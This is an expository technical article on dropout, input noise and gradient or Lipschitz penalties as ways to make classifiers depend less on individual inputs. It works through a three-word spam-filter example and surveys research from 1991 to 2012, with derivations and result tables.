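# Dropout and smoothness regularisation as ways to reduce a model's dependence on individual inputs

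## What it means for a model to depend on an input

Dropout and smoothness regularisation are families of methods for training machine-learning models so that the output depends less on individual parts of the input. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit example data. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Smoothness regularisation limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The ideas behind both go back to the early 1990s.

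Spammers change their vocabulary quickly, so a word such as "hurricane" can mark spam reliably in a filter's training emails and then lose its meaning, or stop appearing, once the filter is in use. Globerson and Roweis (2006) gave this example in *Nightmare at Test Time*, along with a digital camera that feeds a face-recognition system and loses a few pixels over the years. Any classifier that attached too much weight to one of those pixels would do badly. They advised against giving heavy weight to any single input, "however informative it may seem at training time". Spammers can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) described how they could get mail past a real filter by taking advantage of the way it counted words.

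Ordinary testing does not reveal this kind of dependence. A filter that relies on the word "hurricane" does well on any test set from the same month as its training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in an introduction to AI safety that even sophisticated systems fail on inputs that differ meaningfully from the training data, and that people cannot always guess which inputs those will be. Attackers cause some failures deliberately. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition step in the second half of 2020. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be resilient to faults and inconsistencies, and to deliberate manipulation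 of inputs, once those duties apply.

### A filter with three inputs

Suppose an email reaches the filter as three numbers: how often, per hundred words, "hurricane", "donate" and "urgent" occur. Each number is one input dimension, or input feature. (A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.) The filter computes a score,

$$s(x) = 4x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 3,$$

and blocks the email if the score is above zero. A model with many classes computes one score per class and picks the largest. An email that contains each word once per hundred words, $x = (1, 1, 1)$, gets a score of 3, and the filter blocks it.

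The loss measures how badly the score fits the correct label. For a spam email, a common loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, which is 0.05 at a score of 3 and 1.31 at a score of −1. Training lowers the average loss over the examples.

The input gradient lists the rate at which the score changes with each input, here $(4, 1, 1)$. It measures the model's sensitivity at a given point. This filter is linear, so the gradient is the same for every email, but in a neural network it varies from one example to the next. Most methods in this field use the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the score.

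A norm measures the size of such a list as a single number. The L0 norm counts the non-zero entries, so $(4, 1, 1)$ has L0 norm 3. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values and gives 6. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{18}$ or about 4.24. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 4. Norms also measure changes to an input, where the choice of norm matters because each one, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes, describes a different attacker. A limit on the L-infinity norm lets the attacker change every pixel of an image slightly, while a limit on the L0 norm lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount.

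A second filter has weights $(2, 2, 2)$ and the same threshold, and it also gives the email a score of 3. The table shows how much the email must change to bring each filter's score to zero or below.

| Measure of the change | Lopsided filter (4, 1, 1) | Even filter (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted outright (L0) | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
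| Largest change to any one count (L-infinity) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Spreading the weight evenly doubles the number of words a spammer must delete, but it doesn't help against a spammer who trims all three counts a little. This follows from a general rule, which *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states for the loss. A small change of size $\varepsilon$, measured in the $L_p$ norm, can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the $L_q$ norm of the input gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For a change limited in the L-infinity norm, the matching gradient norm is L1, which is 6 for both filters.

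### Three kinds of change

Much confusion about robustness comes from using the one word for protection against quite different things.

A few inputs may be deleted or changed arbitrarily, as when pixels die, medical tests are missing, or a spammer drops one telltale word. The natural measure of such a change is L0, which counts the changed inputs and ignores how far each one moves. The effect on the model's score depends on how much of the score depended on those inputs.

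When many inputs each change slightly, their small effects on the score add up, even if no single pixel changes enough for a person to notice. Researchers usually measure the size of the overall change with the L2 or L-infinity norm, which are more convenient than realistic. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. For example, someone writing malware can change as much of the program as they like, as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues still defend the norms on the grounds that a model that fails such a narrow test will almost certainly fail a more realistic one, though passing proves much less.

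The data as a whole may also differ between training and use, which is called distribution shift. Suppose a real relief charity sends an appeal that contains all three words at the same rates as the spam. Both filters block it. The relation between the words and the label has changed, but nobody altered an email, so there is no change to an input whose norm one could limit. "Hurricane" was a spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

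A short derivation in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives the cost of such a feature. Let $h$ be the model's prediction, $y$ the correct value, and $\bar h$ the same prediction averaged over the spurious feature, with the other features held fixed. Then, on the new data,

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2].$$

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. It cannot be negative, so dependence on the feature can only add to the error. The equation holds only if the feature carries no information about $y$ in the new data beyond what the other features carry, which is a strong condition. If the feature loses only part of its predictive value, the argument applies only to the part it loses.

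The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. A dead pixel in one camera is a deletion, but if every camera of that make loses the same pixel, the data as a whole have shifted. Fog substantially alters nearly all the pixels of a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, treat fog, snow, blur and a dozen other corruptions separately from attacks.

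### Average and worst case

Their separation rests on a distinction that cuts across all three kinds of change. For corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich average a classifier's accuracy over changes that occur with some frequency in the world and pay no regard to the classifier. An attacker tailors the change to the classifier. In terms of the loss $L$, the average-case and worst-case quantities are

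$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta,\,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input, drawn at random on the left and chosen to do the most damage on the right.

The gap between random and worst-case changes can be very large when there are many inputs. Suppose the score is equally sensitive to each of the photograph's 150,528 input dimensions, and each is shifted by the same small amount. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs, to about 388 times the effect of a single shift. If every shift goes in the harmful direction, the total is 150,528 times that effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call this accumulation of effects the mark of adversarial noise. Deletion can also be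 random or worst-case. Globerson and Roweis considered deleting features at random but worried that this might not match what happens in practice, so they built their training method around the most harmful deletion.

Carlini and colleagues argue that the worst case matters for safety even where there is no attacker. A system that fails one time in a billion looks perfect under random testing, since a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search may find it, and if a strong search doesn't, random inputs probably won't either. That is a good argument for worst-case tests, but a poor result on one does not imply that the system will fail in everyday use. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial changes take little compute to find but rarely occur by chance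 unless they are large. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers mostly test against street noise, chatter and wind, because those are always present.

Real attackers do not always look for the mathematical worst case. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred their images.

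### The methods

Dropout sets a new random selection of values to zero at each training step. Input dropout does this to the inputs. In the three-word filter, for example, each count might have a 50% chance of becoming zero every time the training procedure uses an email. Hidden dropout does it to a neural network's internal units, the intermediate values between input and score. After training, dropout is normally turned off and the model uses all its values.

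Smoothness regularisation is any penalty or constraint in training that limits how fast the output changes as the input changes. The most direct form adds the size of the input gradient to the loss, so that training minimises

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|,$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient of the loss and the number $\lambda$ sets how much a steep slope costs relative to a wrong answer. The choice of norm is part of the method. A penalty of this form acts on the slope at the training examples, and whether the slope stays low elsewhere is a matter for experiment.

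The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. It is a single figure for the whole model, whereas the input gradient is local. With L2 as the measure, the constant is 4.24 for the lopsided filter and 3.46 for the even one. It guarantees that no input change shorter than 3/4.24, or 0.71 (the figure in the table), can bring the lopsided filter's score from 3 to zero. The constant is informative only alongside the score, because dividing all the weights and the threshold by 100 also divides the constant by 100 without changing any verdict.

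### Measuring success against an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Two research groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks in 2013. The best-known countermeasure, adversarial training, alters the training inputs within a set limit to raise the model's loss as much as possible, then trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. In practice, the search for the most harmful change is approximate, so Brau and colleagues class adversarial training as a method that increases robustness without guaranteeing any.

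Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. It is easily confused with the attack's success rate, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes the two. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 30 of those 90, the attack's success rate is one third and the model's robust accuracy is 60%.

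That 60% is an upper limit, since a better attack might flip more predictions. Certified robust accuracy gives a lower limit. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that the prediction stays correct under every change up to a stated size. The true figure lies between the two limits. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong prediction may also have a valid certificate, which is why the certified figure counts only correct predictions.

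The upper limit is only as reliable as the attack used to find it, and weak attacks have made many defences look stronger than they were. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find changes that increase the loss. If we multiply every weight in the lopsided filter by 100, and the threshold too, the email's score becomes 300, but no verdict changes and deleting "hurricane" still gets the spam through. However, the loss is now so flat around this email that 32-bit arithmetic rounds its gradient to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it to include any defence that works by making the gradient useless, whether too small, too noisy or wrong in direction, and whether or not the designer intended it. The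 problem persists despite many warnings, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks it among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, knowing how it works. This is easy for the inflated filter, because the attacker can follow the gradient of the score, which is a hundred times steeper than before. Real defences take more work to break, but researchers using adaptive attacks circumvented 13 of them in one exercise that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

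So a claim that some training method "makes models robust" can't be checked unless it specifies the change, its size and, if there is an attacker, the attack. The even filter withstood one more deletion than the lopsided one, but it was no better against a slight shift in every count, and it still blocked the charity's appeal. For dropout, gradient penalties and Lipschitz bounds, we therefore need to know which of the three kinds of change each helps against, and by how much.

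## Noise, gradient penalties and deleted features, 1992 to 2011

By 1992, researchers could make a small neural network less sensitive to its inputs by adding random noise to the training examples or by penalising the input gradient. Methods that prepare a model for missing inputs followed in the 2000s, first for linear classifiers such as spam filters and then for neural networks.

### Noise as a gradient penalty

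Training with noise means adding a small random number to every input each time the training procedure uses an example, without changing the correct answer. This makes it hard for the network to fit any single point exactly, because the point keeps moving. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy Input Data*, pointed out that noise effectively blurs the function the network is learning, which for many kinds of noise is approximately a smoothness penalty. The drawback is that training needs many more passes through the examples to average out the noise.

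Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out which penalty it is. Take a network with one output $f(x)$, a correct value $y$ and the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$, and write $r = f(x) - y$ for the residual. Add noise $\xi$ to the input. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives the new output:

$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac12 \sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

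Subtract $y$, square the result and drop everything beyond second order in the noise:

$$(f(x+\xi)-y)^2 \approx r^2 + 2r\sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \Big(\sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 + r\sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

Now average over the noise. If it has zero mean, the second term vanishes. If the noise on different inputs is uncorrelated and has variance $\sigma^2$, then $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and to zero otherwise, which leaves

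$$r^2 + \sigma^2 \|\nabla_x f\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\, r \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The middle term is the squared input gradient. The last one is a nuisance: it can be negative without limit, and second derivatives are expensive to compute. Other researchers had got this far by 1993. Bishop's contribution was to show that the last term does not matter at the minimum. The function that minimises squared error is the average of $y$ for each $x$, and small noise moves that minimum only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. At the minimum, then, $r$ averages out to something of order $\sigma^2$ at each $x$, and the whole last term is of order $\sigma^4$. Training with noise therefore gives the same function as minimising

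$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2\big].$$

(Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the error, which halves everything. The published formula also has a stray extra ½ on the second-derivative term, a slip that does no harm because the term drops out.)

The result requires the noise to be small, with zero mean and no correlation between inputs, but it can be Gaussian or uniform, for example. There must also be enough data for the residuals to average out, though individual residuals may still be large, and the network must be flexible enough to come close to the average of $y$. The equivalence applies only to the finished model, because the two objectives differ away from the minimum and training may therefore proceed differently.

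For a linear model the second derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact. The gradient is the list of weights, so noise adds $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, which is the standard penalty that statisticians call ridge and neural-network researchers call weight decay. That sum is 18 for the filter with weights (4, 1, 1) and 12 for the even filter (2, 2, 2), so noise favours the even filter, even though the training procedure uses no information about deleted words.

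A network can have large weights without having a steep output, so weight decay and the gradient penalty are not equivalent. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) compared the two in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, using two standard collections of handwritten digit images, MNIST and USPS, and a binarised version of MNIST with only black and white pixels. They penalised the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each input.

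| Training method | MNIST test error | Binarised MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

Noise and the Jacobian penalty perform almost equally well, as Bishop's result predicts, and on MNIST they differ by only two images in 10,000. Weight decay does worse than both, and on the binarised digits it does worse than no penalty.

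Adding noise to a network that already had a well-tuned Jacobian penalty still lowered the error a little, though it should have gained nothing if the two methods were fully equivalent. Rifai and colleagues explain that a Jacobian penalty evaluated at noisy points also penalises the output's second derivatives, or curvature, which keeps the output flat over a wider region. They are warier than Bishop of plain noise, because the nuisance term can reward high curvature while the network's predictions are still too high or too low on average, and because no real training run averages over infinitely many noisy copies. The errors in the table are for clean images, so they are evidence about generalisation. In a separate test with Gaussian noise added to the test images, the network trained with both methods was the most robust.

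### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun (1991) directly penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, and followed it with the journal article *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992). They wanted small changes in a character's image to leave the network's outputs unchanged. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes their penalty as $\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2^2$, the basic gradient penalty with a squared L2 norm.

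Double backpropagation is named for running backpropagation twice. The first run starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers to find how the loss changes with each weight. Continuing past the first layer gives the loss's rate of change with respect to each input, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of these rates. Training must then find how the penalty changes with each weight. Because the penalty depends on the weights through both the forward and the backward pass, the second run has to go back through both, as if the network were twice as deep. Drucker and Le Cun derived the formulas for a network with a single hidden layer, and modern software now derives them automatically for any network.

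This penalty is close to the one that noise produces, but it isn't the same. Drucker and Le Cun penalised the slope of the loss, while Bishop's formula contains the slope of the output. With squared error, the chain rule gives $\nabla_x L = 2r\,\nabla_x f$, and so

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 = 4r^2\,\|\nabla_x f\|_2^2.$$

The double-backpropagation penalty is thus largest on examples that the network gets badly wrong and zero on examples that it fits exactly, however steep the output is there. Penalising the output's slope avoids this but takes more computation because, as Etmann notes, the full Jacobian of a network with $C$ outputs requires $C$ penalties of this kind instead of one. The choice between the two matters more when someone is attacking the network, and such attacks renewed interest in gradient penalties after 2014.

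A network should respond to some changes in its input. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 when tilted slightly, but it becomes an 8 if its two loops are closed. In 1991 Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed a related method that trains the network's derivatives only along chosen distortions, such as small rotations, for which the designer knows what the derivatives should be.

Researchers still penalise changes in a model's output along a chosen direction. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. They found the direction in the network's internal values that tracks the background, and penalised changes in the bird score along that direction. Accuracy on the worst-performing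 combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty.

Some penalties from this period used gradients, and others used noise or deletion. For a linear score $w \cdot z$ and an unwanted direction $v$ of length 1, all of these penalties are zero under the same condition, $w \cdot v = 0$. This is because the slope along $v$ is $w \cdot v$, a random shift of size $\xi$ along $v$ changes the score by $\xi\,(w \cdot v)$, and deleting the component of $z$ along $v$ changes it by $-(z \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$.

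When the aim is only to reduce a model's dependence on an input, noise, gradient penalties and feature deletion are no longer interchangeable. Deleting an input $x_j$ from a linear classifier changes the score by $w_j x_j$, so the effect depends on the input's value in each example. Adding noise to the count of the word "hurricane" has the same effect on an email that mentions it ten times as on one that never does.

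### The feature-deletion game

Globerson and Roweis were dissatisfied with the existing penalties in 2006 for roughly this reason. They accepted that weight decay and similar penalties spread weight more evenly among the inputs, but found them too generic, because such penalties don't depend on which inputs matter for a particular classification task. They wanted the task to determine how much weight on a single input is too much.

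They started from the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier of the time. Code the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $y\,w \cdot x$ is then positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with confidence. The machine chooses weights that minimise

$$\frac12\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \big[1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i\big]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. An example therefore costs nothing once its margin reaches 1, and $C$ sets the price of errors relative to the weight penalty.

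Globerson and Roweis modelled feature deletion as a game. The designer picks the weights, then an opponent who knows them sets $K$ inputs of each training example to zero, choosing the deletions that increase the loss most. Input $j$ contributes $y\,w_j x_j$ to the margin, so the opponent deletes the $K$ inputs with the largest contributions. If $m_i$ is the sum of those contributions for example $i$, the loss becomes $[1 - y_i\,w \cdot x_i + m_i]_+$.

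Both filters give the spam email with one mention of each word a margin of 3, so neither has any loss in ordinary training. With $K = 1$, the opponent's move reduces the lopsided filter's margin to −1, which gives it a loss of 2. The even filter's margin falls to 1, so its loss is still zero.

The difficulty is computational. The designer minimises over weights, but inside that problem sits the opponent's maximisation, and the two sets of variables multiply each other. Two steps remove the difficulty. First, let the opponent delete inputs partially, by any fraction $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1, as long as the fractions add up to $K$. This changes nothing, because the best choice is still to delete the top $K$ completely. Second, linear-programming duality turns the maximum into a minimum with the same value:

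$$m_i = \min_{z_i,\,v_i}\; K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i\, w_j x_{ij}, \quad v_{ij} \ge 0.$$

One can read $z_i$ as a threshold and $v_{ij}$ as the amount by which contribution $j$ exceeds it. For contributions of 4, 1 and 1 with $K = 1$, a threshold of 1 leaves one excess of 3, and the total is 4, the largest contribution. With a minimum inside a minimum, the designer can solve for everything at once:

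$$\min_{w,\,t,\,z,\,v}\; \frac12\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \big[1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i + t_i\big]_+ \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i \ge K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij}$$

together with the constraints above. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves to a guaranteed optimum. It is larger than the ordinary problem, since it has a variable for every input of every example. Globerson and Roweis put the practical limit at about a thousand examples with a thousand inputs each.

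Their opponent may delete different inputs from each example. In the problems that motivated the method, such as a dead pixel in a camera or a word that spammers have stopped using, the same input is missing from every example. They also considered an opponent who must delete the same inputs from every example. That version is less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to solve it unless the possible deletions are few enough to list.

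They tested it against an ordinary support vector machine in three settings. The first used synthetic examples with 20 inputs, labelled by a rule that gave the first input a weight of 5 and each of the others −2. At test time they deleted the first input with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. The ordinary machine's error rose steadily with that probability, while the game-trained classifier's error, with $K = 1$, stayed roughly constant.

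For the digit test, Globerson and Roweis took 12 pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, and trained on just 50 images of each digit. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. Again the game-trained classifier lost less accuracy than the ordinary machine. However, the deletions were random, and $K$ and the ordinary machine's settings were chosen on held-out images with the same number of pixels missing. Both classifiers were therefore tuned for the number of deletions they would face, which a designer may not know in practice. The best $K$ was also well below the number of deleted pixels, about 25 for 50 deletions on the pair 4 and 7, because a worst-case deletion does much more harm than a random one.

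Pictures of the deletions show that, with 50 deletions, the opponent turned an 8 into something very like a 5, and a 9 into something like a 7. A 9 without its loop is arguably a 7, so with a large $K$ the game penalises the classifier for a reasonable answer.

The two spam tests also used 50 training emails each. One drew on a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 inputs, the other on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox with 185 inputs. On the public collection, the game-trained filter did better even when no inputs were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the data may have been changing over time, or that the ordinary filter was overfitting so small a sample. If overfitting was the cause, the game would be a good general-purpose penalty, regardless of how well it protects against deletion. On the private mailbox, the game-trained filter did better up to about 20 deleted words,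 after which neither filter beat always guessing the more common class. Globerson and Roweis report no test that trained on older mail and tested on newer mail, so the "hurricane" problem remained untested.

### The case for dense weights

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, kept the opponent but replaced the game's penalty, the squared L2 norm of the weights. They objected that this penalty lets a classifier put a large weight on one input and compensate with small weights elsewhere. It spreads weight over equally useful inputs, as with the two filters, but if one input matches the label perfectly, most of the weight will go there. An L1 penalty is even worse at spreading weight, because it produces sparse classifiers, in which most weights are exactly zero. Many researchers were then trying to make classifiers sparse, but Dekel and Shamir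 argued that sparse classifiers are more vulnerable to deleted or corrupted inputs than dense ones, which use many inputs at moderate strength. They therefore capped the largest weight by limiting the L-infinity norm.

Each input can also have a value that reflects its importance. The opponent may then delete any set of inputs whose total value is at most $N$. A similar duality argument keeps the training problem manageable.

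In their cleanest experiment, they generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary inputs, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and then added two copies of the resulting label as extra inputs. Both their method and a support vector machine made no errors when one copy was deleted at test time. When both were deleted, the support vector machine's error rose to 0.477, close to chance, because it had learned almost nothing from the other 20 inputs. Their method's error was 0.22, close to the best possible error of about 0.2 given the flipped labels. But they had marked the two copies as ten times as valuable as the other inputs and set the budget to cover exactly those two, which gave the method advance information about which inputs might be deleted.

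The tests on real data don't depend on that advantage to the same degree. Dekel and Shamir repeated the random-deletion tests on spam and on the digits 4 and 7, and their classifier did clearly better than both the support vector machine and the earlier game-based classifier. They then ran the test that Globerson and Roweis had left out, in which an opponent deletes each test example's most valuable inputs, and the support vector machine did far worse than their classifiers. One of the spam tests gave every input the same value, so it used no prior knowledge.

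When inputs are replaced by random values instead of deleted, a dense classifier can still work even if most of them are corrupted, provided enough inputs carry the same information. The contributions of the intact inputs all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to their number, while those of the $N$ corrupted inputs mostly cancel and their sum grows only with $\sqrt{N}$.

The argument fails if an attacker chooses the corruptions, because their effects then no longer cancel. A cap on the largest weight also does not help against a slight change to every input. The harm from such a change depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 784 times larger for a classifier with 784 weights at the cap than for one whose only nonzero weight is at the cap. The denser classifier's scores may also be larger, which offsets some of the harm, but density does not guarantee the same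 protection against small changes to all inputs as it gives against the loss of a few.

### Denoising and contractive autoencoders

Both ideas, deleting inputs and limiting slopes, then moved into neural networks through the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input without labels. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a list of internal values $h$, and a decoder computes an approximation of $x$ from $h$. In the late 2000s researchers used autoencoders to find good starting weights for deep networks, one layer at a time, before training them with labels.

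Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, set a fixed share of the inputs to zero, chosen at random each time, and trained the network to rebuild the complete original. They reasoned that the structure of an image shows up in many pixels at once, so a good internal representation should hardly change when some of the pixels are missing. An autoencoder with enough internal units can also reach a useless solution by simply copying its input, and masking prevents this because the network has to infer the missing values from the others.

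They knew Bishop's result and distinguished their method from it because their corruption is large and destroys information, so the network must "fill in the blanks" and not merely be smooth. The derivation above does not hold here, because setting a bright pixel to zero is too big a change for a Taylor expansion to describe, and the average change isn't zero, since masking only moves values towards zero. In their experience, autoencoders with ordinary weight decay did not give the same jump in performance. However, they masked inputs only in the first stage. The later training with labels used intact inputs and did not require the classifier to keep coping with missing ones. Four years later, dropout added random masking to the training with labels.

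Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, replaced the random corruption with a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian:

$$\|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt input (other measures of the rebuilding error are possible). The two terms pull against each other. On its own, the penalty would make the internal values constant, but then the decoder could not tell one digit from another. The encoder therefore has to stay sensitive to the ways in which the training examples really differ, and can become flat in all other directions. For the usual encoder, where $h_i$ is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum with weights $W_{ij}$, the penalty has a simple form:

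$$\sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2.$$

The penalty takes little compute. It can be small because the weights are small or because the internal values lie close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. Rifai and colleagues report that the results equalled or surpassed those of denoising autoencoders across a range of datasets, and that networks initialised with the learned weights reached the lowest classification errors of any such method at the time.

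The slope at a training example is a poor guide to how the function behaves further away. The noise study of the same year gives the example of a function with an infinitely thin spike at each training point, where the slope is zero at the tip and infinite right beside it. A follow-up, *Higher Order Contractive auto-encoder* (2011), added a penalty on the encoder's second derivatives, estimated from random samples, because the Jacobian penalty alone covers only tiny corruptions of the input. The extra term extends the flat region somewhat further from each example.

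## How dropout spreads reliance across inputs, 2012 onwards

Dropout extended random masking from a network's inputs to its internal units. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training examples that don't recur in new data. They were not trying to reduce reliance on individual inputs, and whether dropout does so depends a good deal on where the masks are applied.

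### The algorithm

Each time the network trains on an example, dropout leaves out each hidden unit with probability one half. It then computes the thinned network's output and the gradient, and updates the weights of the remaining units. A network with $n$ hidden units has $2^n$ thinned versions, which all share one set of weights.

After training, twice as many units are active as before, so Hinton and colleagues halved every unit's outgoing weights to compensate. The usual convention today, which Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, follows, puts the rescaling into training instead. With dropout rate $d$, a unit's value $h_j$ becomes

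$$\tilde h_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } d,\\ h_j/(1-d) & \text{with probability } 1-d.\end{cases}$$

The average of $\tilde h_j$ is $h_j$, so the trained network needs no correction. Input dropout applies the same formula to the inputs $x_j$, usually at a lower rate. Hinton and colleagues masked 20% of the pixels in their digit images and found that keeping more than half of the inputs is often better.

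Rescaling preserves the average of each weighted sum, but the full network's output generally differs from the average output of the thinned networks because later layers are nonlinear. A softmax output exponentiates the class scores and normalises them into probabilities. In a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the full network's probabilities are exactly the normalised geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities. This is because the logarithm of each probability is a class score minus a term common to all classes, and the score is linear in the masks, so averaging the logarithms amounts to averaging the scores.

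### Units that rely on each other

Hinton and colleagues argued that overfitting comes partly from co-adaptation, in which a hidden unit is useful only alongside particular other units that correct its errors. Suppose one unit adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 4. Together they contribute 1, as do two units that add 0.5 each. With a dropout rate of one half and the remaining outputs doubled to compensate, the first pair contributes 2, 10, −8 or 0, depending on which units are kept, and the second pair contributes 2, 1, 1 or 0. Both pairs average 1, but the standard deviation is 6.4 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Training therefore moves the network away from the first arrangement.

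"Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors" (2012) includes images of first-layer features learned from handwritten digits. The features learned with dropout resembled pen strokes, while those learned without it were hard to interpret. Hinton and colleagues took this as confirmation that dropout makes units less co-adapted, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from the appearance of 100 randomly chosen units per network. The test errors are stronger evidence for dropout.

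| Data | Without dropout | Hidden dropout | Hidden and input dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), errors in 10,000 | 160 | about 130 | about 110 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% | not reported |
| Large photographs (ImageNet, 1,000 classes) | 48.6% | 42.4% | not reported |

The figure of 160 errors is the best earlier published result for a comparable network, and the runs with dropout also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, so dropout may not account for all of the drop to 130. On both photograph collections, Hinton and colleagues chose the network design that did best with dropout and then tested it with and without dropout. This somewhat favours dropout, though the six-point fall in error rate on ImageNet is still large.

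Only the digit experiment separates the effects of masking in each of the two places. All the test images were intact, so these results don't show what happens when an input goes missing.

Hidden dropout could leave a network's reliance on one input untouched. Suppose a spam filter has 800 hidden units that all copy the count of the word "hurricane" and together add 4 to the score. With hidden dropout at one half, that contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.14, because the remaining copies make up for the missing ones. Input dropout at the same rate hides the word from all 800 units at once, so the standard deviation is 4. Hidden dropout encourages the network to keep spare copies of its internal values, but this doesn't reduce its reliance on an input if every copy depends on it.

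### The penalty behind input dropout

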